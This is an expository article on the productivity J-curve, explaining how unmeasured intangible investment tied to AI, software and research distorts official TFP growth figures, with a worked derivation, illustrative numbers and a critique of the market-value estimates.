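# The Productivity J-Curve: Unmeasured Investment and the Payoff from AI

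## What the productivity J-curve claims

The productivity J-curve is the claim that official statistics mismeasure productivity growth as a broadly useful technology spreads. At first, firms put a lot of work into things that statisticians do not record as output, such as training, new routines and reorganised departments, so measured growth is lower than true growth. Later, when this work starts to raise recorded output, measured growth is higher than true growth. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) named the claim and formulated it mathematically in *The Productivity J-Curve*.

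A hypothetical furniture maker has 100 workers, each of whom adds $100,000 of value a year, so its recorded output is $10 million. One year it decides to sell online and takes ten workers off the shop floor. Two of them write the ordering software. The other eight redesign the warehouse, rewrite the procedures for handling orders and retrain to run the new system. Furniture output drops to $9 million. Statisticians count software as an investment, so they add $200,000 for the code, but they add nothing for the other $800,000 of work. The firm's recorded output has fallen by 8 percent, even though it has the same people and machines as before.

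The next year all 100 workers are making furniture again and output is $10.2 million. The extra $200,000 is the return on the $1 million of work that went into the new system. Recorded output has risen about 13 percent, from $9 million. If the work on the system is counted as output, the totals for the three years are $10 million, $10 million and $10.2 million. The firm's efficiency did not change in any year, because the third-year gain came from using the asset it built in the second.

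### How economists measure productivity

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. It can rise because workers have more equipment (capital deepening) or because total factor productivity (TFP) rises. TFP is output relative to the combined labour and capital used to produce it. Economists can't observe TFP directly, so they infer its growth through growth accounting. They estimate how much of output growth is due to labour and capital, and attribute the remainder to TFP.

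Suppose output grows by 3 percent, hours worked by 1 percent and the capital stock by 3 percent, and workers receive two thirds of all income. Labour then accounts for about 0.7 points of the growth and capital for 1 point. The remaining 1.3 points count as TFP growth. Economists described this remainder as a "measure of our ignorance" before they named it the Solow residual, after Robert Solow.

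Total factor productivity (TFP) growth is calculated as a remainder, so any mistake in the other figures ends up in it. Statisticians should count intangible capital (lasting productive assets without physical form, such as software, trained staff and redesigned processes) as output when firms create it and as an input when they use it. TFP growth looks too low if they miss it as output, and too high if they miss it as an input, because the asset's contribution is then counted as TFP growth.

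Brynjolfsson and colleagues expect the measurement problem to be worst with a general-purpose technology. They use Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg's 1995 definition, which has three criteria: firms use the technology widely, it keeps improving, and it prompts further inventions in the fields that use it. Steam power and electricity are the standard historical cases, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that AI, particularly machine learning, also qualifies. The third criterion matters most to their argument because many of the follow-on inventions are new ways of organising a business, which leave little trace in the accounts. They also propose that a technology that generates no significant intangibles would not, at that moment, count as general-purpose. Under this test, general-purpose technologies involve hidden investment by definition, so the link between the two can't be cited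 as a discovery.

### What the national accounts count

Whether an asset is hidden depends on accounting convention, which has changed over time. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the country's national accounts, began to treat software as investment in 1998 and research and development in 2013 (Santiago Calderón, 2026, *Toward Economics Statistics On*). Before those dates, it treated a firm's spending on either as an ordinary running cost. It still treats spending on training, process redesign and organisation building that way, as well as spending on compiling data for a firm's own use. However, a database that a firm builds to sell or license already counts as an asset.

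The US accounts follow the 2008 edition of the System of National Accounts, the international standard for measuring an economy. In June 2025 the UN Economic and Social Council endorsed its successor in the resolution *System of National Accounts 2025* (2025). The new standard changes the rule on data. Data that an organisation produces and uses for more than a year will count as a fixed asset, and statisticians will value it at what it cost to make. The target for countries to adopt the change is 2029–2030.

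For AI, the change is mostly in labelling. The United Nations' *Report of the Intersecretariat Working Group on National Accounts on the recommendations* (2023) placed AI systems within computer software, which already counted as an asset. The United Nations' *Digitalisation*, a draft chapter of the standard, adds that countries should ideally report AI separately within that category. Under the draft, statisticians record no investment when an AI program improves through use, on the ground that the cost is probably small, though they may assume that such a program lasts longer. Many firms will have no AI asset to record, because the working group recommended treating software subscriptions as purchases of a service unless the licence is long-term.

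None of this covers the furniture maker's eight retrained workers. The working group left the valuation of human capital outside the core accounts, and its proposed extension for intellectual property includes data and marketing assets but not reorganised production.

The change for data offers a small real-world test of the J-curve argument, because BEA has recalculated past growth as if own-use data had always been an asset. Santiago Calderón finds that the US economy then grew 0.07 percentage points a year faster from 2002 to 2024, while TFP growth comes out slightly lower. BEA's summary of this work, *Reclassifying Own-Account Data as a Capital Asset*, explains that part of what had looked like productivity gains was really the accumulation of capital. So an uncounted asset can distort measured productivity, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues say. The effect is modest and matches the later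 stage of the J-curve, when official figures overstate productivity growth. An average over 22 years could hide an early dip. The estimates are also based on wages in occupations that BEA judges to produce data, scaled up for other costs, so they would miss any value beyond what the data cost to make.

### Solow's paradox and the work behind the claim

The J-curve addresses a puzzle that predates the current wave of AI. In 1987 Solow wrote in the *New York Times Book Review* that one "can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Businesses had been buying computers for about two decades, yet productivity growth had slowed. US labour productivity growth later rose to 2.8 percent a year from 1995 to 2004, then fell to 1.3 percent a year from 2005 to 2016. Growth also slowed in 28 of the 29 other countries with comparable data. *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern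 Productivity Paradox* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2019), first circulated in 2017, describes a return of Solow's paradox, with AI in place of computers.

Most of the ideas behind the J-curve already existed. In 1990, the economic historian Paul David described how factories took a generation to redesign their layouts around electric power, and only then got the full benefit. Elhanan Helpman and Manuel Trajtenberg's "A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap" showed in 1994 how a general-purpose technology can produce alternating periods of investment and returns. In 1996, Andreas Hornstein and Per Krusell treated learning as the crucial investment, because people take time to acquire the skills and knowledge that new equipment requires, and productivity can suffer in the meantime.

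These accounts explain why a payoff might be slow, but correcting the statistics requires an estimate of how much investment is missing. To address that problem, Shinkyu Yang and Brynjolfsson combined growth accounting with the theory behind Tobin's q, a firm's market value divided by the cost of replacing its recorded assets, in an unpublished 2001 paper. If investors pay far more for a firm than its recorded assets would cost to replace, some of the difference may be the value of unrecorded assets. The 2019 essay used this idea to explain the J-curve informally, and *The Productivity J-Curve* turned the explanation into formulas and estimates. In the journal version, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) estimate that the level of US TFP at the end of 2017 was 15.9 percent above the official figure.

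The name comes from international trade. When a country's currency falls, its trade balance first worsens because imports immediately cost more, then improves as buyers switch to domestic products. Lawrence Summers suggested the analogy.

### Three ideas with one name

"J-curve" can refer to an error in the statistics, a real fall in a firm's performance, or just a delay, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

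Brynjolfsson and colleagues use "J-curve" to mean the error in measured productivity. The furniture maker's measured figures dipped in the year it built its system, but it lost nothing, because $800,000 of unrecorded work left it with assets worth $800,000. It also had a short wait for the payoff, which came the next year.

Now suppose the firm buys a finished ordering system from a vendor and retrains nobody. For six months orders go missing and customers cancel, until the vendor finds the fault. The firm has made less furniture with the same staff and machines, so the official figures are correct to show a fall in its TFP. The firm has built no hidden asset, so its productivity will later return to normal but won't rise above it as a result.

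The line between this case and the first is less sharp than the labels suggest. If the clerks spent those six months learning how to run an online business, the firm gained skills in exchange for the lost output. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say such adjustment costs can count as a kind of intangible asset, because anyone reproducing the working system would have to incur them too. Whether a bad year was a loss or an investment then depends on whether it produced anything lasting, which that year's output figures cannot show.

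The gains from a technology can arrive late without productivity first falling or being mismeasured. The furniture maker could wait ten years to sell online, until enough of its customers shop that way, and then install a system that works on the first day with no retraining. Its productivity would stay flat for a decade and then rise, and the statistics would be correct throughout.

A large technological shift may well bring slow adoption, worse performance at firms that adopt, and mismeasured productivity all at once. The redesign of factories for electric power took a generation, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that this work also went unmeasured. But neither slow adoption nor a survey in which firms do worse after adopting a technology shows that total factor productivity (TFP) statistics are wrong. Showing that requires evidence of the unmeasured assets themselves.

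### Other explanations for weak productivity growth

The simplest alternative is that people overrate the technology. Robert Gordon, the best-known pessimist among economists, thinks productivity growth has been in long-run decline, the burst from 1995 to 2004 was a one-off, and the economy has returned to its normal slow growth. Brynjolfsson and colleagues concede in the essay that history offers some support for this kind of scepticism. Nuclear power never became too cheap to meter, and in 1967 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky expected the problem of artificial intelligence to be largely solved within a generation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that giving up on optimism would be premature when knowledgeable investors and researchers are staking money and time on the technology. This reply is weak by itself, since nuclear power had knowledgeable backers too.

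Weak demand is another possible explanation for the slowdown after 2004, for which the J-curve paper cites Summers's 2015 article "Demand Side Secular Stagnation". In this account, spending is too low, and firms that cannot sell more have little reason to invest, however good the available technology is.

Another proposed explanation for the slowdown is that GDP misses much of the value of free digital goods. People spend hours a day on social networks and downloaded media, which add little to GDP because they cost users little or nothing, whatever their value to those users. This explanation also involves mismeasurement, but of consumption, while the J-curve concerns uncounted investment. The essay gives this explanation little weight. Several studies with different methods and data, including one by Syverson, found that mismeasurement was not the main cause of the slowdown. Earlier decades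 also had uncounted benefits, so free goods could explain a slowdown only if the uncounted part had grown much faster than before.

Another possible explanation in the essay is that a few firms capture the gains while others waste resources fighting over them. Two of the most profitable early uses of AI were ad targeting and automated trading, where one firm's gain is often another's loss. The authors themselves favoured delay as the explanation. In an early abstract, excerpted by DeLong (2017) in *Should-Read*, they call lags "likely to be the biggest reason for paradox". That explanation concerns when the benefits arrive, so it could be right even if the errors in measured TFP turned out to be small. In the later paper, they do not attribute the slowdown after 2004 to hidden investment.

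Several of these explanations could be true at once, but they have different implications for future productivity growth. If Gordon is right, growth will stay low. If weak demand is the problem, growth should recover when spending does, with or without a new technology. Uncounted free goods may never show up in measured output. The J-curve predicts that measured TFP growth will rise, but that the rise will be partly an illusion, because some of it will be the return on unrecorded investments that firms made years earlier.

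## Why measured productivity is first too low and later too high

The furniture maker's hidden work is missing first from its measured output and later from its measured inputs. In *Understanding AI and Productivity*, Syverson (2026) compares employees who redesign an organisation with the same employees putting up an office building. Accountants would record the building as investment output and then as capital. They record the redesign as neither, though they still count the wages. The missing output makes measured productivity too low and the missing capital makes it too high, so the net error depends on which omission is larger at the time.

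### Adding hidden capital to the standard calculation

Brynjolfsson and colleagues derive the size of the two errors in the January 2020 revision of their paper. They start with the standard production function:

Y = A × F(K, L)

Y is measured output, K is the capital that statisticians count, L is labour, F is the rule that turns these inputs into output, and A is TFP. Let w be the wage and r the cost of using one unit of capital for a year, so that wL/Y is labour's share of output and rK/Y is capital's share. Let g( ) stand for the growth rate of whatever is in the brackets. If markets are competitive, and doubling every input doubles output, then:

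g(A) = g(Y) − (rK/Y) × g(K) − (wL/Y) × g(L)

This is the Solow residual.

Now suppose that firms also build and use intangible capital that nobody counts. U is the stock of it, I is the amount that firms add in a year, and φ (phi) is the price of one unit relative to ordinary output. The year's hidden investment is therefore worth φI, and true output is Y + φI:

Y + φI = A′ × G(K, U, L)

A′ is true TFP, and G is a production function with hidden capital as a third input. Let R be the income that hidden capital earns in a year, and let η (eta) be hidden investment's share of true output, φI/(Y + φI).

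With φ constant, true output grows at a weighted average of the two growth rates, (1 − η) × g(Y) + η × g(I). True TFP growth is what remains after subtracting the growth of all three inputs, each weighted by its share of true output. True output is larger than measured output, so each of these shares is (1 − η) times the share of measured output. This gives:

g(A′) = (1 − η) × [g(Y) − (rK/Y) × g(K) − (wL/Y) × g(L)] + η × g(I) − (1 − η) × (R/Y) × g(U)

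The part in square brackets is the Solow residual again. Subtracting the whole expression from g(A) gives the mismeasurement gap, which is measured TFP growth minus true TFP growth:

gap = η × [g(A) − g(I)] + (1 − η) × (R/Y) × g(U)

The first term is the missing output, which is negative whenever hidden investment grows faster than measured TFP. The growth rate of hidden investment matters as well as its size. If firms spend the same large sum on retraining every year, the omission makes official output too low every year but does not lower its growth rate.

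The second term is the missing input. Growth in the hidden stock raises measured output, and the standard calculation counts the increase as TFP growth. This term is positive as long as the stock is growing and earning a return.

Measured productivity is too low when recorded workers and machines make unrecorded assets, and too high when unrecorded assets help to make recorded goods. Neither error arises when unrecorded assets are used only to make more unrecorded assets, because the official figures then leave out both the input and the output.

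### Three stages in numbers

The figures below are illustrative, not estimates. Measured output is 100 in each stage.

| | Early | Later | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden investment (φI) | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Growth of hidden investment | 30% | 2% | 2.5% |
| Income of hidden capital (R) | 0.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Growth of the hidden stock (U) | 20% | 8% | 2.5% |
| Measured TFP growth | 1.0% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
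| True TFP growth | 1.47% | 1.13% | 1.42% |
| Gap, in percentage points | −0.47 | +0.37 | +0.08 |

In the early stage, η is 2/102, or about 2 percent. Hidden investment is growing by 30 percent while measured TFP grows by 1 percent, so leaving out this investment from output lowers measured growth by 0.57 points. Leaving out the hidden stock from inputs raises it by only 0.10 points, because that stock still earns very little. Official TFP growth is therefore about half a point too low.

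Most of that error arises because work moves out of recorded production. Brynjolfsson and colleagues give an equivalent formula that separates the effect of a change in hidden investment's share of output from the effect of a constant share. If measured output is growing by 3 percent in the early stage, the rising share accounts for 0.53 points of the 0.57-point error.

In the later stage, hidden investment is twice as large but has almost stopped growing, so the missing output lowers measured growth by only 0.02 percentage points. The hidden stock now earns 5 and is still growing by 8 percent, which adds 0.38 points. Official growth is therefore too high in this harvest phase. Between the two stages, measured TFP growth has risen from 1.0 to 1.5 percent, while true growth has fallen from 1.47 to 1.13 percent.

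In the settled stage, hidden investment and the hidden stock grow at the same 2.5 percent rate. The two errors nearly cancel, leaving official growth slightly too high.

### What the J shape depends on

The numbers in the table were chosen to trace a J. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that their framework "does not mathematically imply a generalized pattern" for the two errors over time. They argue that a J is likely for economic reasons, because firms have to build a new kind of asset before they can use it. As an exception, they note that the hidden stock might grow faster than hidden investment at the very start, when the amounts would be too small to matter. In the 2020 abstract, they wrote that hidden investment "leads to" underestimated productivity growth. The abstract of the version published in 2021 uses "can lead to" instead, which fits the mathematics better.

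The argument holds only if adopters make large complementary investments. If they can install a technology and carry on as before, η stays close to zero and so does the gap. Syverson thinks companies cannot simply "plug and play" AI. The amount of complementary investment may vary by country. Bounfour, Edamura and colleagues (2026), in *The Productivity J-Curve from an International Perspective*, apply the J-curve method to listed firms in five countries from 2006 to 2020. They find that hidden investment linked to software lowered measured US TFP growth by up to 1.4 percentage points. The understatement was much smaller in France, Germany, Japan and the UK. They suggest that firms there relied on American software and avoided costly reorganisation. However, their estimates are based on stock-market values, so unusually high US share prices could explain part of the difference.

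The mismeasurement also depends on statisticians missing the investment. Bounfour and colleagues explain that firms often book this kind of spending as a running cost because the resulting asset has no physical form, is specific to the firm and is hard to value. The assumption that statisticians miss the investment is fairly safe for training and reorganisation, but weaker for software, which the US accounts already count as investment. If statisticians count half of an investment, only the other half enters η.

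Official productivity growth is too low only while the missing output outweighs the missing input, which requires hidden investment to keep growing fast. Suppose firms raise hidden investment from nothing to 2 in one year and then hold it there. Official growth is too low that year, then too high for as long as the hidden stock keeps growing and earning returns. A decade-long dip therefore requires hidden investment to grow rapidly for most of the decade.

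Falling hidden investment has the opposite effect. If hidden investment of 4 drops by 20 percent while measured TFP grows by 1.5 percent, the first term alone makes official growth about 0.8 points too high, because staff have gone back to making things that statisticians count. Measured productivity can therefore surge before the hidden assets pay off, just because firms have stopped building them.

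Finally, the assets have to earn a return in measured output. Suppose the furniture maker's ordering system never works and the firm scraps it. Recorded output still falls from $10 million to $9.2 million in the year of the project, but then recovers only to $10 million instead of reaching $10.2 million.

Whether the official figures were wrong during the dip depends on how one values the failed project. With hindsight the system was worthless, so φI was zero and the firm was less productive that year. But national accountants count a new factory as investment at its cost, even if the owner later abandons it. By that standard the work on the system was output at the time, so official growth was too low in the year of the project. Official growth was then too high when workers moved back to recorded production, even though the system never added anything to output. Brynjolfsson and colleagues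 lean towards the second approach, because they infer the value of hidden assets from share prices, which reflect what investors expect. If investors are too optimistic about a technology, the method will count some waste as investment.

Syverson warns that slow measured growth amid wide adoption of AI would not show either that AI has no effect on productivity or that firms are building valuable assets.

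### Errors in growth and errors in levels

The gap is an error in one year's growth rate. The error in the level of TFP is the sum of all the growth errors to date, so it can have the opposite sign from the current year's error.

Suppose that the early and later stages each last ten years. After the first decade, the official level of TFP is about 4.5 percent too low. The error in the level is largest at this point, because official growth then switches from being too low to being too high. Official growth stays too high throughout the second decade, which closes most of the gap, but the level is still about 1 percent too low after twenty years.

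US TFP was an estimated 15.9 percent above the official figure at the end of 2017. This gap in the level of TFP built up over decades, so it does not mean that official growth was 15.9 percent too low in any year, or even that it was too low in 2017.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also describe overlapping technologies, with several J-curves running at once. In the economy-wide figures, the understatement of productivity in one technology's early stage can therefore offset the overstatement in another's harvest phase.

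### When capital's share is a remainder

The derivation assumes that economists can observe what ordinary capital earns. In practice, they often measure labour's share and assume that ordinary capital receives the rest, which is wrong when some capital is hidden. Total income, including the value of hidden investment, is Y + φI, and it goes to labour, ordinary capital and hidden capital. Subtracting wages from measured output Y therefore leaves ordinary capital's income plus hidden capital's income R, minus φI.

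In the early stage R is 0.5 and φI is 2, so ordinary capital appears to earn 1.5 less than it does. The calculation therefore gives too little weight to the growth of ordinary capital and attributes too much output growth to TFP. If ordinary capital is growing by 2.5 percent, measured TFP growth is 1.04 percent instead of 1.0, which offsets a little of the early understatement. In the later stage ordinary capital appears to earn 1 more than it does, so measured TFP growth is 1.475 percent instead of 1.5, which offsets part of the later overstatement.

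Brynjolfsson and colleagues then add an assumption, that hidden capital grows at the same rate as ordinary capital. Their reason is that firms have to buy the two together. The income of hidden capital, which nobody can observe, then drops out, leaving the formula behind their estimates:

true TFP growth = (1 − η) × (measured TFP growth) + η × [g(I) − g(K)]

This method needs no separate measure of the hidden stock, but it can miss much of the harvest phase, which arises when that stock grows quickly while earning a substantial income.

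With ordinary capital growing by 2.5 percent, the formula gives true growth of 1.56 percent in the early stage, fairly close to the correct 1.47. In the later stage it gives 1.40 percent, when the correct figure is 1.13. Official growth at that stage is 0.34 points too high by the remainder method, and the formula accounts for only 0.08 points of that error.

This could matter for software, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues assume that hidden investment accompanies it and report that software investment has grown much faster than capital as a whole. The hidden capital that accompanies software has therefore probably outgrown ordinary capital too. If so, the formula is biased towards showing that official growth is too low.

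### Whether the error ever disappears

Brynjolfsson and colleagues have given different answers about the long run. In their October 2018 version, the problem disappears once investment and capital reach a steady state, even if firms go on making hidden investments. In the introduction to the 2020 revision, they say that some of the error in growth can persist, but in the conclusion they say that none remains in the steady state. In his 2022 slides on the work, Syverson says that the mismeasurement "stabilizes".

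The paper's formula supports the introduction and the slides. If hidden investment and ordinary capital grow at the same rate, the last term is zero, and true growth is (1 − η) times measured growth. In the steady state, η is about 3.8 percent, so measured growth of 1.475 percent under the remainder method corresponds to true growth of 1.42 percent. Official growth therefore stays about 0.06 percentage points too high for as long as the steady state lasts.

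The lasting error comes from overstating labour's share. In a steady state all capital grows as fast as output, so TFP growth equals labour's share multiplied by the growth of output per unit of labour. Suppose wages are 65, measured output is 100 and true output is 104. Labour's share is then 65 percent of measured output but only 62.5 percent of true output. Using the larger share overstates TFP growth by about 4 percent, so a true rate of 1.42 percent appears as 1.475 percent.

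The 2020 revision also states that the standard method gives the correct growth rate when the hidden stock, hidden investment and ordinary capital all grow at the same rate. Under the same formula, this is true only if η or measured TFP growth is zero. The second line of the equation behind the statement omits a term for the growth of ordinary capital, but even with that term restored, there is still an error of η times measured TFP growth.

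A similar problem affects the level of TFP, which can eventually be overstated. Brynjolfsson and colleagues expect the error in the level to shrink in the very long run, because the services of hidden assets should eventually repay the resources that went into them. But this argument is about present values, which discount distant returns, whereas errors in growth rates add up without discounting. In the twenty-year example, the remaining 1 percent error would disappear about 13 years into the settled stage. After that, the official level would be too high and would drift further from the true one each year.

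Research and development is the closest real case to a steady state, because firms have invested in it at a fairly stable rate for decades. After adjusting for the hidden investment that accompanies it, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that US TFP at the end of 2017 was 1.6 percent below the official level. A slight but lasting overstatement of growth would produce a small gap in this direction.

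## Estimating the hidden investment behind research, computers and software

The formula for true TFP growth requires a value for hidden investment, which accountants don't record. Brynjolfsson and colleagues infer it from share prices, using the idea behind Tobin's q.

The furniture maker did $1 million of work on its ordering system, but the accounts recorded only $200,000 of it as software. If investors value the finished system at what it cost, the firm's market value rises by $1 million, or $5 for each dollar of recorded software. This ratio is the intangible multiplier. A multiplier of 5 means that each dollar of recorded software comes with $4 of hidden investment.

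A single firm's value depends on too many things for economists to infer the multiplier from it, so they run a regression across thousands of firms. The regression estimates how much extra market value goes with an extra dollar of one recorded asset, holding the firm's other recorded assets constant. If investors pay a dollar for a dollar's worth of machinery, the coefficient on machinery is 1. Economists interpret any excess over 1 as the value of hidden assets that tend to accompany the recorded one. The coefficient is a correlation, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that hidden assets cause the high valuations.

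### Research and development

Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran this regression on listed US companies from 1962 to 2017, using 268,687 observations, each covering one firm in one year. They compared each company's market value (its shares plus its debt) with its total balance-sheet assets and its stock of research, calculated as past research spending minus depreciation.

Each dollar of total assets was associated with $1.02 of market value, close to the expected $1, and each dollar of research with $2.73. Some of that excess for research reflects other spending by research-heavy firms. When the regression also included a stock of past overheads (selling, general and administrative costs, a rough proxy for organisation building), the estimate for research fell to $1.75, and the estimate for overheads was almost the same. Comparing each firm with itself over time gives lower estimates for research,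 $2.16 without overheads and $1.51 with them.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that each dollar of research is accompanied by about one dollar of hidden assets, or perhaps $2.50 if overheads count as hidden. This ratio varied a lot from year to year, so they adjusted TFP using a separate estimate for each year.

Correcting for the hidden investment behind research leaves TFP at the end of 2017 only 1.6 percent below the official level. The correction is small because research is close to a steady state, so the missing output and the missing input nearly cancel.

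### Computer hardware and software

Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no comparable company data on computers and software, so they assumed a multiplier of 10 for both rather than estimating one. Their main guide was *Intangible Assets* (Hitt, Yang and Brynjolfsson, 2002), which found about $12 of market value for each dollar of computer capital, with a standard error of 4 and a 95 percent confidence interval of about 4 to 20. *The Intangible Benefits and Costs of Investments* (Brynjolfsson and Yang) found up to $10, using eight years of data on more than 1,000 US firms. Brynjolfsson is an author of both studies, so they are not independent support for the assumption.

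With a multiplier of 10, the software correction puts TFP 12.4 percent above the official level at the start of 2017. The hardware correction puts it 3.2 percent above at the end of 2016. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also chart the results for multipliers of 5, 3 and 2. The correction is roughly proportional to the multiplier minus one, which gives these approximate values for the lower multipliers:

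| Multiplier | TFP above official level, software | TFP above official level, hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (their main case) | 12.4% | 3.2% |
| 5 | about 5.5% | about 1.4% |
| 3 | about 2.8% | about 0.7% |
| 2 | about 1.4% | about 0.4% |

If software had the same multiplier as research, its correction would be less than 3 percent.

The two technologies also differ in timing. Software investment has usually grown much faster than other investment. At the end of the 1990s, the uncounted investment accompanying it made official TFP growth too low by as much as 1.25 percentage points a year. That error was close to zero in 2010 and had grown to 0.30 points by the end of 2016. Hardware investment slowed after the dot-com crash and again in the Great Recession. These slowdowns made official growth slightly too high for parts of the two decades before 2017, as the J-curve predicts for a maturing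 technology. According to Syverson's 2022 slides, the early stage is over for hardware and may be over for software.

Combining the corrections, Brynjolfsson and colleagues put TFP 11.3 percent above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9 percent above it at the end of 2017. The 2020 revision describes these as totals for research, hardware and software. The abstract of the published version attributes the 15.9 percent to hardware and software alone, which fits the arithmetic better because gains of 12.4 and 3.2 percent compound to 16.0 percent, and including research would reduce the total to about 14 percent. The 15.9 percent figure therefore depends almost entirely on a multiplier the paper assumes. The only multiplier it estimates produces a small correction in the opposite direction.

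The October 2018 draft gave 22 percent for the end of 2017, with the same assumed multiplier of 10. The software correction was 18.2 percent and the hardware correction 4.4 percent. At least part of the later drop comes from a change in the formula. The draft measured hidden investment relative to official output, while the revision measures it relative to true output, which is larger, and so gives it less weight. (The draft also contains the figure 15.9 percent, but for 2004.)

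### The slowdown after 2004

In the 2020 abstract, Brynjolfsson and colleagues write that the J-curve "can explain the productivity slowdowns often accompanying the advent" of general-purpose technologies. Their own estimates show that it does not explain the US slowdown after 2004:

| TFP growth per year | 1995–2004 | 2005–2017 | Slowdown, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 1.63% | 0.40% | 1.23 |
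| Adjusted for hidden investment | 2.20% | 0.71% | 1.49 |

Official growth figures were too low in both periods, but the error was larger in the first, which included the software boom of the late 1990s. Correcting the figures therefore makes the estimated slowdown larger. The 2018 draft gives the same result with larger numbers and puts the slowdown at 1.68 points.

If measured TFP had kept growing at its 1995–2004 rate, US GDP at the end of 2017 would have been about $3.5 trillion, or 17 percent, higher. The 15.9 percent correction to the level of TFP explains much less of that gap than its size suggests, because most of the correction had already built up by the end of 2004 and so raises the starting point as well as the end.

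According to Syverson's slides, mismeasurement could explain the slowdown only if the error changed in the right direction around 2004. To remove the slowdown completely, the correction after 2004 would have to be 1.80 points a year instead of 0.31. A different constant multiplier would not help. A lower one would shrink the corrections for both periods in roughly the same proportion, bringing the slowdown back towards 1.23 points but not below it.

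Economists who studied other kinds of mismeasurement, including Syverson in 2017, reached similar conclusions. In 2016, David Byrne, John Fernald and Marshall Reinsdorf found that official statistics had missed some of the improvement in computing equipment both before and after 2004. Correcting for this made the measured slowdown in labour productivity slightly larger, because the US had produced more of that equipment before 2004.

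### Monopoly profits and share prices

The market-value method assumes perfect competition. Suppose the furniture maker's new ordering system helps drive local rivals out of business, and investors expect the firm to charge higher prices as a result. The firm's value rises by $2 million instead of $1 million. The multiplier becomes 10, and the method gives an estimate of $1.8 million of hidden investment, although the staff did only $800,000 of unrecorded work. The other $1 million is the value of future monopoly profits, which economists call rents.

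Economists disagree about how much of the excess in share prices consists of rents. In *Rents and Intangible Capital*, Crouzet and Eberly (2023) divide the excess into three parts: the value of intangible assets, rents on physical capital, and rents on intangibles. They find that both parts involving intangibles are significant, particularly in fast-growing sectors, and warn against attributing the whole excess to rents. This only partly supports the J-curve method, because rents on intangibles are not investment. The firm in the example earns its monopoly profits through its ordering system, but no work went into producing the extra $1 million.

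Chiu, Jagannathan and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple Approach to Valuing Intangibles and Rents*, subtract a company's tangible assets and its investment in intangibles from its market value, and argue that most of the remainder is rent. Brynjolfsson and colleagues would treat a similar remainder as hidden capital. In their regression, a dollar of research or overheads is worth about $1.75 even when both count as assets, and they interpret the extra 75 cents as further intangibles. Share prices alone are not enough to determine which interpretation is right.

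Brynjolfsson et al. found that computers were associated with disproportionately high market values at firms that had also adopted a particular cluster of organisational practices. One would expect this if the practices were a hidden asset. But the finding does not rule out rents, since well-organised firms may also face less competition.

If rents inflate the multiplier, the correction to TFP is too large but still in the right direction, because the direction depends on how fast hidden investment is growing.

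### When investors are wrong

Share prices can also be mistaken. Cummins (2005), in *A New Approach to the Valuation of Intangible Capital*, points out that this method valued Yahoo!'s intangibles at more than $100 billion in 2000 and less than a third of that in 2003. Investors may have had good reason to change their expectations about Yahoo!'s profits, but the method requires them to know the value of assets that are by nature extremely hard to value.

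Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that their method needs share prices to be right only on average. Using many firms over 56 years reduces the effect of random errors, but it doesn't correct for a boom that lifts all technology shares at once. In the 2018 draft, they note that their yearly multipliers for research moved in line with share valuations generally. The research assets themselves are unlikely to have changed that quickly.

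Cummins tried to avoid the problem by adding a second measure of each firm's value, the discounted profits that stock analysts forecast. Many analysts overestimated growth in the late 1990s, but their errors may differ from the market's. Cummins also allowed for causation in the other direction. A firm with a successful new product may become more valuable and buy more computers as a result, so in a simple regression the computers would appear to add value that came from the product.

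With both changes, Cummins still found a sizeable return on the organisational capital that comes with information technology, but the estimate was imprecise and considerably smaller than in earlier research. A simple regression on the same data gave much larger estimates. This suggests that a multiplier of 10 could be well above the true figure. However, Brynjolfsson et al. report that their results generally became stronger when they controlled for reverse causation.

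### A fixed ratio of hidden to recorded assets

Brynjolfsson and colleagues apply the multiplier of 10 to hardware and software in every year. They acknowledge that a higher multiplier in recent years would mean more mismeasurement in those years, which could change the result for the slowdown. Their estimates for research vary by year, so there is little reason to expect a constant figure for software. For example, subscribing to an online payroll service probably takes less reorganisation than installing a company's first computer network did.

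The ratio also differs between firms. *The Intangible Gap* (Xiaolan, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) finds that small US firms invest disproportionately more in intangibles than large ones, and that the gap has tripled since 2000. A multiplier estimated from one group of firms may therefore be wrong for another group, or for the same group twenty years later.

The adjustment also assumes that hidden capital grows at the same rate as ordinary capital. Brynjolfsson and colleagues defend this by noting that hidden capital is not new, since the know-how that came with the spread of literacy also went uncounted. But hidden capital could have existed in the past without growing at the same rate as machines and buildings.

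Finally, the regression detects only hidden assets that accompany recorded ones. It misses management improvements that a firm makes without buying software or doing research, as well as assets that governments or whole industries build, such as shared technical standards. These omissions make the estimate of hidden capital too low, while rents make it too high, and nobody knows which error is larger.

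### Measuring intangibles without share prices

The main alternative is to add up what firms spend, an approach Carol Corrado, Charles Hulten and Daniel Sichel developed in a 2009 paper. They estimated business spending on items such as training, branding and organisation building, and counted the part of each they judged to have lasting value as investment. For the furniture maker, this method would add the $800,000 in wages, whatever happened to the share price. BEA's experiment with own-use data uses the same principle.

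A cost-based estimate excludes monopoly profits and stock-market bubbles. But researchers have to decide which spending counts and how quickly each asset loses value, often with little evidence. They can also miss work that appears in no budget, such as the hours office staff spend learning a new system from each other.

In theory, the two methods should agree. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that firms invest until the value of one more unit of a hidden asset equals its cost. If the market-value estimate is much larger than the cost-based one, either the list of costs is incomplete or share prices reflect something other than investment.

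The productivity slowdown remains under both methods. In *Intangible Capital and Modern Economies*, Corrado, Haskel and colleagues (2022) present estimates of US and European productivity that include intangibles. Although intangible capital grew relatively quickly, they still have to explain why productivity growth has slowed since the global financial crisis.

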